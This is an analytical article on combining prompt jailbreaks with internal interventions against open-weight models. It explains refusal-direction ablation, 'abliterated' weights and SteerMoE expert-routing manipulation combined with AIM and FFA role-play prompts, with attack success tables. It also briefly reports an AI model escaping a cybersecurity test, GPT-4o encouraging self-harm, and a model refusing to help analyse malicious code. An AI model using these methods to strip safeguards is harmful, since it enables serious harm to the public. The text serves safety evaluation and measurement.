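# Combining Jailbreak Attacks on Open-Weight Language Models: Interaction, Independence and Measurement

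## Open-weight models, refusal training and the two kinds of attack

A language model predicts text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and its weights are the billions of trained parameters that determine those predictions. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download, run and alter. Developers train most chat models, open or closed, to refuse requests for help with serious harm. A jailbreak is any technique that gets such a model to comply anyway. Some jailbreaks change only the wording of the request, while others change the computation inside the model. Someone who has the weights can do both at once. The two attacks might reinforce each other, overlap so much that the second adds nothing, or weaken each other. An evaluator who tries them one at a time cannot tell which of these happens, and so cannot say how much unsafe behaviour a released model can still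 produce.

An open-weight release includes less than an open-source one. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) compares sixteen notable open releases and finds that none includes the information about training data that the standard definition of open source requires. Outsiders can inspect and change the finished network, but they mostly have to guess what text it was trained on.

### What a download allows

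The user of a closed model sends text to the developer's server and gets text back. The developer can update, restrict or withdraw the model and can see who is using it and for what, as CTC at West Point, a counter-terrorism research centre, notes. Developers of closed models also tend to add filters that screen requests and answers.

Most of this no longer applies once the weights are public. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, point out that a developer can ship filters with the weights, but a user who runs the model can trivially switch them off. No central operator watches for misuse. Users can also fine-tune the model, which means continuing its training on data they choose, and even benign fine-tuning can bring out harmful behaviour. People have already fine-tuned thousands of open-weight text models to disable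 their safeguards. Casper and colleagues think that enough fine-tuning on enough data will undo any safeguard, so a developer can at best make removing it onerous.

A developer also cannot take back an open-weight release. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a closed model, and outside evaluators then found that it flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI went back to an earlier version. It could not do the same with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that people were downloading more than three million times a month from Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, when Casper and colleagues wrote. A developer can make an open-weight model harder to get by no longer serving it, but existing copies still work and their owners can keep sharing them. For an evaluator, a weakness in an open-weight model is therefore a lasting property of that version, whereas the developer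 of a closed model may soon patch one. An attacker can also probe the open-weight model in private for as long as they like.

The same access is also useful for defence. In *China’s open AI models are testing America’s approach to AI safety*, Hall describes how an experimental OpenAI model broke out of a cybersecurity test in the summer of 2026 and got into Hugging Face's systems. Hugging Face investigated with a Chinese open-weight model because the commercial American models it tried first had refused to analyse some of the malicious code. Research on what happens inside a model when it refuses also depends on open weights, because outsiders can't examine the internals of closed models.

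### How widely people use them

By late 2026, open-weight models handled a large share of the world's AI traffic, though the share varied by platform. *State of AI 2026* (OpenRouter, 2026) reports that on OpenRouter, a marketplace through which developers reach models from dozens of labs, the open-weight share of tokens rose from 31% in the week of December 1, 2025 to 78% in the week of November 23, 2026. On Vercel's AI Gateway, which also routes requests to many models, the share was 56% in August, according to *Open weight models process majority of AI tokens for the first time* (Kitson, 2026). Large companies adopted open-weight models later. *Open-Weight AI Model Use Quadrupled in Enterprises* (Blake, 2026) cites the Databricks AI Index, in which the open-weight share of enterprise tokens rose from 7.3% in July to 30.9% by November. The index counts only traffic to models that Databricks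 itself hosts.

Price probably explains much of the gap between 31% and 78%. Software agents send 79% of OpenRouter's tokens, and cheap models suit them because they reread long contexts many times. But closed models still receive nearly three quarters of what customers spend on OpenRouter. None of these services can count models that people run on their own machines.

Download counts are a crude measure of some of that private use. Fortune (2026) reported in August that Alibaba's open-weight models had passed three billion downloads in six months, and that developers had built more than 300,000 derivatives of its Qwen family. Lambert and Brand (2026), who track about 1,500 of the main open models, report that Chinese models overtook American ones in the summer of 2025. Mozilla cites an average capability gap of about four months between the best open models and the best closed ones. If that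 is right, the best open-weight models, once they stop refusing, can do roughly what the best closed models could do four months earlier.

### How a model learns to refuse

Developers build a chat model in two broad stages. In pretraining, the network learns to predict the next token across trillions of tokens, and it acquires most of its knowledge of chemistry, programming and other subjects. Post-training then uses far less data to shape how the model behaves. In one method, supervised fine-tuning, the developer supplies example conversations, including harmful requests answered with polite refusals, and adjusts the weights to make similar answers more likely. In another, preference optimisation, people or another model compare candidate answers, and the developer adjusts the weights to make the preferred ones more likely.

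Neither method deletes what the network learned earlier. Casper and colleagues cite evidence that a model's knowledge is hard to remove or even to change much. Refusal is better thought of as a tendency, added on top of that knowledge, to start a certain kind of answer when a request looks harmful. A jailbreak only has to stop that tendency from taking hold, since the model already has the knowledge.

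Some developers try to keep dangerous knowledge out of a model by filtering its pretraining text. Casper and colleagues report that this has substantially reduced models' knowledge of topics related to biological weapons, in one case using less than 1% of the training compute. Filtering seems to work best for whole scientific domains and poorly for behavioural tendencies such as toxicity or refusal, and one version that researchers applied to gpt-oss was ineffective. Other developers try "unlearning", which erases selected knowledge or behaviour from a trained model. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) classes it as promising but early-stage. The second key update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), a government-backed review of the science, warns that people with the skill to fine-tune a model can often reverse such changes. Where filtering has worked, a jailbroken model complies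 but can give less help, and an evaluator who records only whether the model refused will miss the difference.

### The residual stream

Nearly all current language models are transformers, which are stacks of similar layers. For every token in the text, the network keeps a vector, a list of numbers that is often several thousand long. The vector starts as a stored representation of the token. Each layer takes the vector as input and adds its output back to it. This running total is called the residual stream.

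A layer adds to it twice. First comes attention, which draws in information from earlier tokens, and then a feed-forward network, which works on each token separately. With $x_i^{(l)}$ for the vector of token $i$ as it enters layer $l$:

$$\tilde{x}_i^{(l)} = x_i^{(l)} + \mathrm{Attn}^{(l)}\big(x_{1:i}^{(l)}\big), \qquad x_i^{(l+1)} = \tilde{x}_i^{(l)} + \mathrm{FFN}^{(l)}\big(\tilde{x}_i^{(l)}\big)$$

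After the last layer, the model converts the vector into a score for every token in its vocabulary, then converts the scores into probabilities for the next token. Because layers add to the stream rather than overwrite it, anything a person inserts partway through reaches every later layer.

### Mixture-of-experts layers

Many of the strongest recent models, open and closed, replace the single feed-forward network in a layer with several parallel ones, called experts, and run only a few of them for each token. This lets a model have far more parameters than it uses for any one token. OLMoE 1B-7B, a small research model, has about seven billion parameters and uses roughly one billion of them per token.

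A small trained component called the router decides which experts run. Marbut, Wheeler and Olson (2026), in *Decomposing Refusal Steering in Mixture-of-Experts Models*, set out the usual scheme. The router $\Psi$ multiplies the token's vector $x$ to give one score per expert. A softmax, which exponentiates the scores and divides by their total, turns them into probabilities. The layer keeps the $k$ experts with the highest probabilities and adds up their outputs, each weighted by its probability:

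$$r = \Psi x, \qquad p = \mathrm{softmax}(r), \qquad y = \sum_{e \,\in\, \text{top-}k} p_e \,\mathrm{FFN}_e(x)$$

Suppose a layer has four experts with scores of 2, 1, 0 and −1, and $k$ is 2. The softmax gives probabilities of about 0.64, 0.24, 0.09 and 0.03. The layer runs the first two experts, adds 0.64 times the first output to 0.24 times the second, and does not run the other two. Some model families rescale the selected weights so that they sum to one.

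The router takes the residual stream as input, so rewording a prompt and adding a vector to the stream in an earlier layer both change which experts run. The two kinds of attack therefore have many opportunities to affect each other in a mixture-of-experts model.

### Prompt attacks and internal interventions

A prompt attack changes only the text the model receives. For example, it may wrap the request in a fictional role or append a string found by automated search. It needs only the access an ordinary user has, so researchers often call such methods "black-box", and it works on both closed and open models.

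Prefilling is a variant in which the attacker writes the first words of the model's reply and the model continues from there. A language model generates each token from all the text before it, regardless of who wrote that text, so a compliant opening makes a compliant continuation more likely. Prefilling is a prompt attack because it changes only text, but it requires control over how the reply starts. Anyone who runs the weights has that control, while users of an online service have it only if the provider allows it.

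An internal intervention changes the model's computation while it runs, or changes its weights. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model has this "white-box" access, which providers of closed models do not normally offer. A routing intervention changes which experts the router chooses, for example by forcing or suppressing particular ones. Activation steering adds a fixed vector to the residual stream, or subtracts one, to shift the model's behaviour, such as toward a topic or a tone. Fine-tuning is also an internal intervention, but it needs training data and more computation.

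### The refusal direction

The best-known internal intervention against refusal came from Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*. They ran a chat model on a set of harmful instructions and a set of harmless ones, recorded the residual stream just before the model began to answer, and averaged each set. Subtracting one average from the other gives a vector:

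$$r = \mu_{\text{harmful}} - \mu_{\text{harmless}}$$

This is the refusal direction. The calculation yields one candidate for each layer and token position, and Arditi and colleagues kept the candidate that controlled refusal best while disturbing other behaviour least. They then used it in two ways. Adding $r$ to the stream on harmless requests is plain activation steering. Removing the direction is a projection. If $\hat{r}$ is $r$ scaled to length one, then $\hat{r}^\top x$ is a single number that measures how far the vector $x$ extends along the direction, and the intervention subtracts exactly that much:

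$$x' = x - \hat{r}\,\hat{r}^\top x$$

The new vector has no component along $\hat{r}$, and its components orthogonal to $\hat{r}$ are unchanged. Steering shifts every activation by the same amount, whereas removal shifts each one by the size of its own component along $\hat{r}$. Arditi and colleagues also proved that editing the weights once, so that no layer can write along $\hat{r}$, has the same effect as intervening at every step. People can share the edited model as an ordinary file. Such models are called "abliterated", and CTC at West Point describes a pilot benchmark that found almost no guardrails on them.

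The attack success rate is the share of harmful test requests that get a harmful answer under stated conditions. The safe response rate is one minus the attack success rate. The judge is the classifier, model or person that labels each answer harmful or safe. Different judges can produce different rates from the same answers.

Arditi and colleagues tested 13 open chat models from the Qwen, Yi, Gemma, Llama-2 and Llama-3 families, with between 1.8 and 72 billion parameters. The unmodified models refused nearly all of 100 harmful instructions. Removing the direction made them refuse less often and give unsafe answers instead. Adding it made them refuse even harmless requests; one declined to list the health benefits of yoga on the ground that yoga can be dangerous. Arditi and colleagues concluded that a single direction was necessary and sufficient for refusal, and reported that adversarial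 suffixes, a kind of prompt attack, weaken the signal along it.

Those models all date from 2024 or earlier and are dense, meaning that every token goes through the same feed-forward network in each layer. The experiments did not test mixture-of-experts models, but Marbut and colleagues found such a direction in each of three, and subtracting it gave success rates of 65% to 95%.

"Necessary and sufficient" is harder to reconcile with another 2024 result. Arditi and colleagues also ran six of the models on 159 requests from HarmBench, a standard test set with its own judge. They tested each model with and without its default system prompt, the standing instructions that come before the user's request.

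| Model | No attack, default system prompt | Direction removed, default system prompt | Direction removed, no system prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 7B | 0.0% | 22.6% | 79.9% |
| Llama-2 13B | 0.5% | 6.9% | 61.0% |
| Llama-2 70B | 0.0% | 4.4% | 62.9% |
| Qwen 7B | 7.0% | 79.2% | 74.8% |
| Qwen 14B | 9.5% | 84.3% | 74.8% |
| Qwen 72B | 8.5% | 78.0% | 79.2% |

The system prompt made little difference for the Qwen models but a large difference for the Llama-2 models. On the largest Llama-2 model, the same edit succeeded 4.4% of the time with the default system prompt and 62.9% without it. The comparison has no figures for unedited models without a system prompt, so removing the prompt could by itself explain some of that rise. I doubt it explains much, because these models rarely complied when unedited.

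## What it means for two attacks to be independent

Papers that combine a prompt attack with an internal intervention sometimes call the two "orthogonal", which can mean that they are composable, statistically independent or mechanistically distinct.

Attacks are composable if an evaluator can apply them at the same time. A prompt attack changes the text and an internal intervention changes the computation, so the two are almost always composable, whether or not the combination works better than either attack alone. Attacks are statistically independent if the success of one has no bearing on the chance that the other succeeds. An evaluator can test this by counting harmful answers. Attacks are mechanistically distinct if they act on different parts of the computation that leads a model to refuse. This last property matters most to defenders, because a repair that blocks one of two mechanistically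 distinct attacks probably leaves the other intact, while a repair to a shared mechanism could weaken both. It is also the hardest to establish, because very different mechanisms can produce the same success rates.

### The four-arm design

Arditi and colleagues do not report Llama-2 results for unedited models without a system prompt, so readers cannot tell how much of the rise in attack success comes from deleting the prompt alone and how much from combining the deletion with the edit.

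A four-arm design fills this gap. The evaluator runs the same requests with no attack, with attack A alone, with attack B alone and with both. The judge and the number of attempts per request must be the same in every arm, since changing either can raise or lower the success rate. The safe response rates in the four arms are $s_0$, $s_A$, $s_B$ and $s_{AB}$, and the matching attack success rates are $p_0$, $p_A$, $p_B$ and $p_{AB}$, so $p = 1 - s$ in each arm.

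The next step is to work out what $s_{AB}$ would be if the attacks were statistically independent. Suppose a request gets a harmful answer if at least one of three things happens: the model complies without any attack, attack A breaks through, or attack B breaks through. Suppose also that none of these affects the chance of the others. The answer is then safe only if all three fail to happen, and the probabilities multiply. If A fails to break through with probability $a$ and B with probability $b$, then

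$$s_A = s_0\,a, \qquad s_B = s_0\,b, \qquad s_{AB} = s_0\,a\,b = \frac{s_A\, s_B}{s_0}.$$

This independence prediction divides by the safe rate with no attack because each single-attack arm already includes the requests that the model would have answered anyway, and multiplying their safe rates counts those requests twice. For example, if the safe rate is 95% with no attack, 80% under A and 60% under B, the predicted safe rate under both is 0.80 × 0.60 / 0.95, or about 51%, so the predicted attack success rate is about 49%. A measured success rate well above 49% suggests that the attacks reinforce each other, and one well below it suggests that they overlap or interfere.

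Berzuini and Dawid (2013), in *Stochastic Mechanistic Interaction*, give the same formula and note that computer scientists call it a "leaky noisy OR". They illustrate it with two players who each try to knock over their own pin. A bigger ball improves a player's chances, but if the players are independent, it does not affect the other player's aim.

### Bliss independence

The formula comes from research on poisons. In *The toxicity of poisons applied jointly*, Bliss (1939) sorted mixtures of poisons into three types, the first of which has constituents that act "independently and diversely". Pharmacologists still use the resulting rule, now called Bliss independence. *Statistical determination of synergy based on Bliss definition of drugs independence* explains it by treating the drugs as acting in sequence. Drug A leaves some fraction of the cells alive, and drug B then kills the same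 share of the survivors as it would of untreated cells, so the surviving fractions multiply. Two drugs that block 50% and 60% of viral targets should together block 80%, because the second blocks 60% of the half the first missed. This version has no division because it assumes no cells die without treatment.

Pharmacologists also conflate the statistical and mechanistic claims. *Mathematical modeling of multi-drugs therapy*, the source of the antiviral example, presents the rule as assuming that each drug attacks a different stage of viral replication by a different mechanism. But the formula contains only surviving fractions, so two drugs might satisfy it despite sharing a mechanism, or violate it despite having different ones.

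Bliss also allowed for the possibility that the organisms most sensitive to one poison are the most sensitive to the other. Vakil and Trappe (2019), in *Drug Combinations*, give this version in terms of the fractions affected, where A is the more potent drug and $r$ is the correlation between the two sensitivities:

$$E_{AB} = E_A + E_B\,(1 - E_A)\,(1 - r)$$

With $r = 0$ this is ordinary Bliss independence. With $r = 1$ the second drug adds nothing.

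Correlation of this kind is likely in jailbreak tests, because some requests are easier to get answered than others by any method. Suppose that each attack succeeds 80% of the time on half of the requests in a test set and never on the other half. Each attack then has a 40% success rate overall, and the independence prediction is 1 − 0.6², or 64%. But if the attacks are independent on each request, the combined success rate is 96% on the easy half and 0% on the hard half, or 48% overall. An evaluator who looked only at the averages would wrongly conclude that the attacks interfere with each other. It is safer to sample several answers per request, calculate the prediction for each request, and then average the predictions.

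A combined score higher than expected for independent attacks doesn't always mean that any request needed both attacks. Suppose attack A works on one half of the requests and attack B works on the other half. Each scores 50%, and the combination scores 100%, compared with the 75% expected if the attacks were independent.

### The sum bound

A stricter test avoids this second mistake. Suppose first that the model always gives the same answer to the same input, so that each attack either works on a request or doesn't. If the combination works only on requests where A alone or B alone works, then the successes of the combination all lie inside the successes of A and the successes of B put together. Their number cannot be larger than the two totals added up:

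$$p_{AB} \le p_A + p_B$$

If $p_{AB}$ is larger than $p_A + p_B$, some requests must have succeeded with the combined attack but with neither attack alone. This is a joint effect, and it occurs in at least a fraction $p_{AB} - p_A - p_B$ of requests. In the example with two separate halves, the combined rate equals the sum, so the test correctly finds no evidence of a joint effect.

Epidemiologists use this test to check whether two exposures cause disease together. VanderWeele and Knol (2014), in *A Tutorial on Interaction*, explain that an excess over the sum means that some people would fall ill if they had both exposures but not if they had only one. *General theory for interactions in sufficient cause models with dichotomous exposures* (2013) extends the test to any number of causes. A combined rate below the sum does not rule out a joint effect on many requests, because the two attacks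 may each succeed alone on mostly the same requests. If the two single rates add up to 100% or more, the combined rate cannot exceed their sum.

An evaluator can test the same request under all four conditions and count the requests on which only the combination worked. Epidemiologists cannot observe the same person under all four conditions, because a person either smoked or did not. The sum bound is most useful when a paper reports the rates but not the results for individual requests.

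A direct count from single samples overstates joint effects, because most chat models pick each token at random according to its probability, so the same input can get a refusal on one run and a harmful answer on the next. If a request succeeds half the time under A, half the time under B and half the time under the two combined, the second attack adds nothing. Yet with one answer per arm, there is a one-in-eight chance that the combination succeeds and both single attacks fail, which would be counted as a joint effect.

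Comparing average rates still works, but the conclusion is weaker. If the combined rate exceeds the sum of the two single rates, then for at least some requests, the probability of success under both attacks is greater than the sum of the two single probabilities. The probability predicted under independence is never above that sum, so those requests also violate independence. Berzuini and Dawid developed their theory for random outcomes of this kind and proved that an even smaller excess is enough if neither attack ever lowers the chance of success.

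### One mechanism or two

A large joint effect does not imply that the attacks act on different mechanisms, as two simple models show.

In the first model, refusal depends on a single quantity, the safety margin. The language model refuses a request if its margin is positive and gives a harmful answer if it is negative. Margins are normally distributed across requests, with mean 3 and standard deviation 1, and each attack lowers every margin by 1.5. With no attack, a request succeeds only if its margin is more than three standard deviations below the mean, which happens 0.13% of the time. Either attack alone lowers the mean to 1.5 and succeeds on 6.7% of requests. Both together lower it to 0 and succeed on 50%.

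The independence prediction is 12.8% and the sum of the two attacks' separate success rates is 13.4%. The combination exceeds that sum by about 37 percentage points, even though the model contains no second mechanism. Both attacks push on the same quantity, and about 43% of requests have margins large enough to withstand either attack alone but not both together. The excess over the sum is smaller than this share because the two attacks alone succeed on exactly the same requests, which the sum counts twice.

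An early version of this model appears in Bliss (1935), who treated each organism as having a tolerance to a poison and showed that normally distributed tolerances give an S-shaped curve of deaths against dose. More recently, *Steering Externalities* (Xiong, He et al., 2026) proposes a margin account of why activation steering makes jailbreaks easier.

In the second model, the network has two separate checks, and either one is enough to trigger a refusal. Attack A disables one check and attack B disables the other. Each attack alone fails on every request because the remaining check still works, but the combination succeeds on every request.

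| Model | No attack | Either attack alone | Both attacks | Independence prediction | Sum of single rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared margin | 0.13% | 6.7% | 50% | 12.8% | 13.4% |
| Two separate checks | 0% | 0% | 100% | 0% | 0% |

The two rows differ only because the second model is so simple, and a more complicated version reproduces the first row. Suppose neither check fires on 0.13% of requests, only the first fires on 6.55%, only the second fires on another 6.55%, and both fire on the remaining 86.77%. Where both fire, the combined attacks disable both checks on 36.77% of all requests and fail on the other 50%. The success rates are then 0.13%, 6.7%, 6.7% and 50%, as in the shared-margin model, so no statistical test on those four rates can tell the models apart.

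Medicine has examples of both kinds. *Analysis of drug combinations* describes a simulated drug for which a dose of 4 has 25% of the maximum effect and a dose of 8 has 91%. If a researcher labelled the two halves of the larger dose as different drugs, Bliss independence would predict about 44%, and the drug would appear to have strong synergy with itself. Vakil and Trappe report more generally that the Bliss rule overstates synergy when the response rises steeply with dose. For the opposite case, VanderWeele and Knol imagine a disease that occurs only when two proteins are both absent. One gene variant stops production of the first protein, and another stops production of the second. Only people with both variants fall ill, though the variants never come into contact.

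Results for individual requests also help distinguish the shared-margin model from the messier two-check model. When each attack is used alone, the two succeed on the same requests in the shared-margin model and on almost entirely different ones in the two-check model. This evidence is weaker when the language model samples its answers, because either attack will then sometimes succeed on a request where both checks are unreliable.

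An evaluator can also vary the strength of an attack. In the shared-margin model, doubling attack A has the same effect as adding attack B, whereas in the two-check model doubling it has no effect. Loewe additivity, the main rival to the Bliss rule, is based on the same idea and treats one drug as an extra dose of the other. For language models this test is only suggestive, because a stronger intervention disturbs more of the network and may affect a second check by accident. According to Vakil and Trappe, Loewe concluded that statistical methods could not distinguish the mechanisms by which drugs interact. Deciding whether there is one mechanism or two requires measurements inside the model.

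*Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* (Mishra, Khashabi and Liu, 2026) proves that almost surely no prompt can put a model into exactly the internal state that activation steering produces. There are only countably many prompts, so prompts can reach only countably many states in a continuous space. A steering vector moves the model away from those states, and the probability that it lands on another one is zero. Even if someone designs a vector to force a match at one token, the states almost surely diverge at the next. The paper concludes that successful steering is not evidence of a weakness that prompts could exploit, and recommends evaluating prompt access and activation access separately.

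The theorem doesn't prove that prompts and steering are mechanistically distinct, because it concerns only exact equality. Even a random nudge far too small to change any answer would move the model off the reachable points. Two states can differ in thousands of coordinates and still have the same safety margin, and if the shared-margin model is right, refusal depends on that margin.

Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, found behaviour that fits such a shared quantity. They gave Llama-3.1-8B up to 128 example exchanges in which the assistant answered in character, for instance as someone with psychopathic traits. At the same time they steered the model toward or away from that character, then measured the probability that its next yes-or-no answer would match. One equation predicted the results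 closely:

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = b + a\,m + \gamma\,N^{1-\alpha}$$

Here $m$ is the strength of steering, $N$ is the number of examples, and the other symbols are constants fitted to the data. The examples and the steering contribute separate terms, which are added together. Across five characters, the correlation between predicted and measured probabilities on held-out data averaged 0.98. This shows that changing the text and changing the activations can have additive effects on the same quantity. The experiment asked a small model questions about personality, so the result may not carry over to harmful requests. It also doesn't show where in the network the two terms combine.

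### How the scale changes the verdict

The left side of that equation is the log-odds, the logarithm of the probability of success divided by the probability of failure. Whether two attacks interact can depend on whether an evaluator measures success in log-odds or in percentages.

Suppose a request starts at log-odds of −6 and each attack adds 3. The success probability is 0.25% with no attack, 4.7% with either attack alone and 50% with both. The attacks do not interact in log-odds, since together they add 6. But in percentages, the 50% success probability is more than five times the 9% that independence predicts. Bigelow and colleagues saw large, sudden shifts of this kind in a model's behaviour when they made the prompt slightly longer or the steering slightly stronger.

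For the shared-margin figures, adding the two attacks' effects in log-odds predicts a combined success rate of 79%, well above the actual 50%. The same four figures therefore count as strong reinforcement when compared with the independence prediction, but as interference on the log-odds scale. On the scale of the margin itself, the attacks do not interact, because each lowers the margin by 1.5 whether or not the other is used.

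The same thing happens with real data. VanderWeele and Knol cite a study in which the risk of lung cancer was 0.11% for people with neither exposure, 0.67% with asbestos, 0.95% with smoking and 4.5% with both. The combined risk is far more than the sum of the single risks, but less than the 5.8% given by multiplying the risk ratios. They point out that two causes that each have some effect must interact on the additive scale, the multiplicative scale or both. A claim that two attacks "interact" or "compound" therefore means little unless the writer says what their combined effect was compared with.

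Percentages suit an evaluator who wants to know how many more harmful answers a combination produces, and the independence prediction and the sum bound both use them. Log-odds are more useful for predicting what happens at other attack strengths. On every scale, if adding attack B reduces the success rate of attack A, then B interferes with A.

### Rates near 0% and 100%

Interaction is hard to see when success rates are close to 0% or 100%. In the following figures, the shared-margin model and the two attacks are the same as before, and only the average starting margin changes.

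| Average starting margin | No attack | Either attack alone | Both attacks | Independence prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.1% | 0.0% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 6.7% | 50.0% | 12.8% |
| 1 | 15.9% | 69.1% | 97.7% | 88.7% |

For the most robust model, both attacks appear useless, alone and together, although together they use up half of the average margin. A third attack of moderate strength might then succeed surprisingly often. For the weakest model, the combination exceeds the prediction by only 9 points, because there is little room above 88.7%. The single rates add up to 138%, so the sum bound cannot detect anything. Bigelow and colleagues saw the same ceiling effect: after enough examples in the prompt, the model's behaviour was close to its maximum at every steering strength, and steering had almost no effect.

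A small gap between the combined rate and the prediction is informative only when the rates are in the middle of the range. An evaluator can often bring them into the middle by choosing harder requests or weaker versions of the attacks.

### What small samples allow

Many jailbreak tests use between 50 and a few hundred requests, and an attack that never succeeds in such a test may still work some of the time. If the true success rate is $p$, the chance of seeing no successes in 50 independent requests is $(1-p)^{50}$. The upper end of a standard 95% confidence interval is the value of $p$ at which this chance falls to 2.5%:

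$$p = 1 - 0.025^{1/50} \approx 7.1\%$$

So 0 of 50 is compatible with a true rate of about 7%. With 0 of 400 the limit falls to 0.9%.

Comparisons between arms are even less certain. In one test with 50 requests, Xiong and colleagues found that steering raised a prompt attack's successes from 5 (10%) to 10 (20%). The 95% intervals are about 3% to 22% and about 10% to 34%. Even if the steered model yielded on the original five requests plus five new ones, five changes in the same direction would occur by chance about 6% of the time.

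Testing the sum bound requires even larger samples, because it combines the errors of three arms. Suppose two attacks each succeed on 10% of requests and the combination succeeds on 30%, which exceeds their sum by 10 points. If each arm is a separate sample of 100 requests, the 95% interval for the excess is about −2 to 22 points, so the test is inconclusive. With 400 requests per arm, the interval is about 4 to 16 points.

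In a small test, results for individual requests are more informative than totals. Suppose each attack alone succeeds on 0 of 50 requests and the combination succeeds on 10 of 50. Based on the totals alone, each attack's true success rate could be as high as 7%, for a sum of 14%, while the combination's could be as low as 10%. But if the model's answers are deterministic, the individual results show that ten requests succeeded only with the combination. The 95% interval for the share of such requests starts at 10%, which rules out zero.

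## Expert routing combined with role-play prompts in SteerMoE

SteerMoE changes which experts a mixture-of-experts model uses. Fayyaz, Modarressi and colleagues (2026), in *Steering MoE LLMs via Expert (De)Activation*, tested it on OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B with 50 harmful requests. The model answered all 50 safely, both with no attack and with a well-known role-play prompt called AIM. When they changed only the routing, it answered 90% safely. When they combined the routing change with the role-play prompt, it answered none safely. Testing each attack only separately would have put the worst case at 10% unsafe answers instead of 100%.

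### How SteerMoE picks its experts

The method starts from pairs of examples. Fayyaz and colleagues took questions from BeaverTails, a public dataset in which people have labelled answers as safe or unsafe. They paired each question once with an unsafe answer and once with a stock refusal, ran both versions through the model, and counted how often the router chose each expert on the tokens of the answer. Each expert's score is the difference between the two rates:

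$$\Delta = p_{\text{refusal}} - p_{\text{unsafe}}$$

An expert that processes 30% of the tokens in refusals and 10% of the tokens in unsafe answers has a score of +20 points. Positive scores link an expert to safe answers and negative scores link it to unsafe ones.

On every token, SteerMoE raises or lowers the router's scores for the experts with the largest differences. It does not change the model's weights, and the router chooses among the remaining experts as usual. The same procedure can make the model safer or less safe, depending on which group of experts it favours.

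The scores measure only association. All the refusals came from a list of twelve stock sentences, so an expert could score highly because it handles apologetic wording, even if it plays no part in recognising harm. In Qwen3-30B-A3B, the token "Sorry" activated 45 of the 50 experts most strongly linked to safe answers. Suppressing such experts might make a refusal harder to phrase without changing the model's assessment of the request. Marbut and colleagues also found that experts selected by routing statistics are unreliable guides to the refusal signal.

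### Steering without a second attack

SteerMoE's abstract reports that steering raises safety by up to 20 points and lowers it by up to 41. These figures are the extremes of the results on six models. The 41-point drop came from Mixtral-8x7B, whose share of safe answers fell from 66% to 25% on a set of 100 malicious instructions. Mixtral was also the least safe model before steering. On direct requests, unsafe steering left GPT-OSS-120B between 80% and 92% safe, and the smaller GPT-OSS-20B never fell below 96%.

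The 20-point gain came from Qwen3 under the AIM prompt, where safe steering raised the rate of safe responses from 7% to 27% on 60 requests. There was little room for improvement elsewhere, because every model except Mixtral was already at least 98% safe on direct requests.

Other groups have since reported smaller gains from safe steering. *Routing-Aware Safety Alignment for Mixture-of-Experts Models* (Liang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested it on OLMoE and Qwen3 against three prompt attacks, and safety rose by only two to four points each time. *MASCing* (te Lintelo, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested it on seven models against multi-turn jailbreaks, which spread a harmful request over a conversation. Average safety rose from 52.5% to 58.4%, with Mixtral gaining 19 points and GPT-OSS-20B losing one. Both groups were comparing SteerMoE with a defence of their own, so they had little reason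 to optimise it. Still, the 20-point gain looks unusual. Neither group combined unsafe steering with a role-play prompt.

### The combined results

Fayyaz and colleagues combined routing with two prompt attacks. AIM asks the model to play an amoral, Machiavellian chatbot, and FFA uses templates meant to deceive the model. The researchers tested the combination on 50 requests from AdvBench, a standard set of harmful instructions, and used Llama Guard 3, an open safety classifier from Meta, to judge the answers.

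All figures below are safe response rates. The first four columns of figures come from the paper, and the last two are calculated from the formulas for independence and the sum bound. Here the sum bound is the lowest safe rate possible without a joint effect.

| Model | Prompt | No attack | Prompt alone | Routing alone | Both | Independence prediction | Sum-bound minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
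| GPT-OSS-120B | AIM | 100% | 100% | 90% | 0% | 90% | 90% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | FFA | 100% | 100% | 90% | 18% | 90% | 90% |
| Phi-3.5-MoE | AIM | 100% | 96% | 94% | 0% | 90% | 90% |
| Phi-3.5-MoE | FFA | 100% | 100% | 94% | 56% | 94% | 94% |
| OLMoE | AIM | 100% | 100% | 88% | 36% | 88% | 88% |
| OLMoE | FFA | 100% | 92% | 88% | 70% | 81% | 80% |
| Qwen3-30B | AIM | 98% | 2% | 60% | 2% | 1% | 0% |
| Qwen3-30B | FFA | 98% | 48% | 60% | 48% | 29% | 8% |

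In the first five rows, the combination succeeded far more often than independence predicts, and more often than the sum bound permits without a joint effect. Fifty requests are enough to establish this. For GPT-OSS-120B with AIM, the 95% intervals put the true success rate at no more than 7% for the prompt alone, no more than 22% for routing alone, and at least 93% for the combination. In the other four rows, the lower limit for the combination also exceeds the sum of the two upper limits. If the model always gives the same answer to the same input, at least 45 of the 50 requests to GPT-OSS-120B got a harmful answer only when both attacks were present.

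The result for OLMoE with FFA is less clear. The combination left 70% of answers safe (95% interval about 55% to 82%), compared with the 81% expected if the attacks acted independently, so there may be a modest joint effect or none.

The results were different for Qwen3. AIM alone succeeded on 98% of requests, which left almost no room for routing to improve on it. FFA alone left 48% of answers safe, and adding the routing change did not alter that share, although independence predicts 29%. Interference could explain this result, but so could overlap between the requests on which each attack succeeds. Routing alone succeeded on 20 requests and FFA alone on 26. If all 20 were among the 26, the combination would succeed on 26, as it did. The paper doesn't give results for individual requests, so readers can't check whether they overlap.

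The prediction of 29% may also be too low. The steered Qwen3 gave safe answers to 74% of the full AdvBench set of 500 requests, compared with 60% of these 50. Using 74% would raise the prediction to about 36%, which is within sampling error of 48%. The safest reading of that row is that routing did not help FFA on Qwen3, and that the sample is too small to show whether routing made FFA less effective.

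### The same combination on other requests

Fayyaz and colleagues repeated all four arms on GPT-OSS-120B with 315 requests from MultiJail, a set of harmful prompts in several languages. They had chosen the experts using only English examples.

| Language | No attack | AIM alone | Routing alone | Both | Independence prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 99.7% | 100% | 94.3% | 9.5% | 94.6% |
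| Italian | 100% | 100% | 90.2% | 11.4% | 90.2% |
| Thai | 99.4% | 100% | 87.9% | 7.3% | 88.4% |

This is better evidence than the original 50 requests, because the sample is six times as large and the result is nearly the same in all three languages. However, it comes from the same group, using the same judge.

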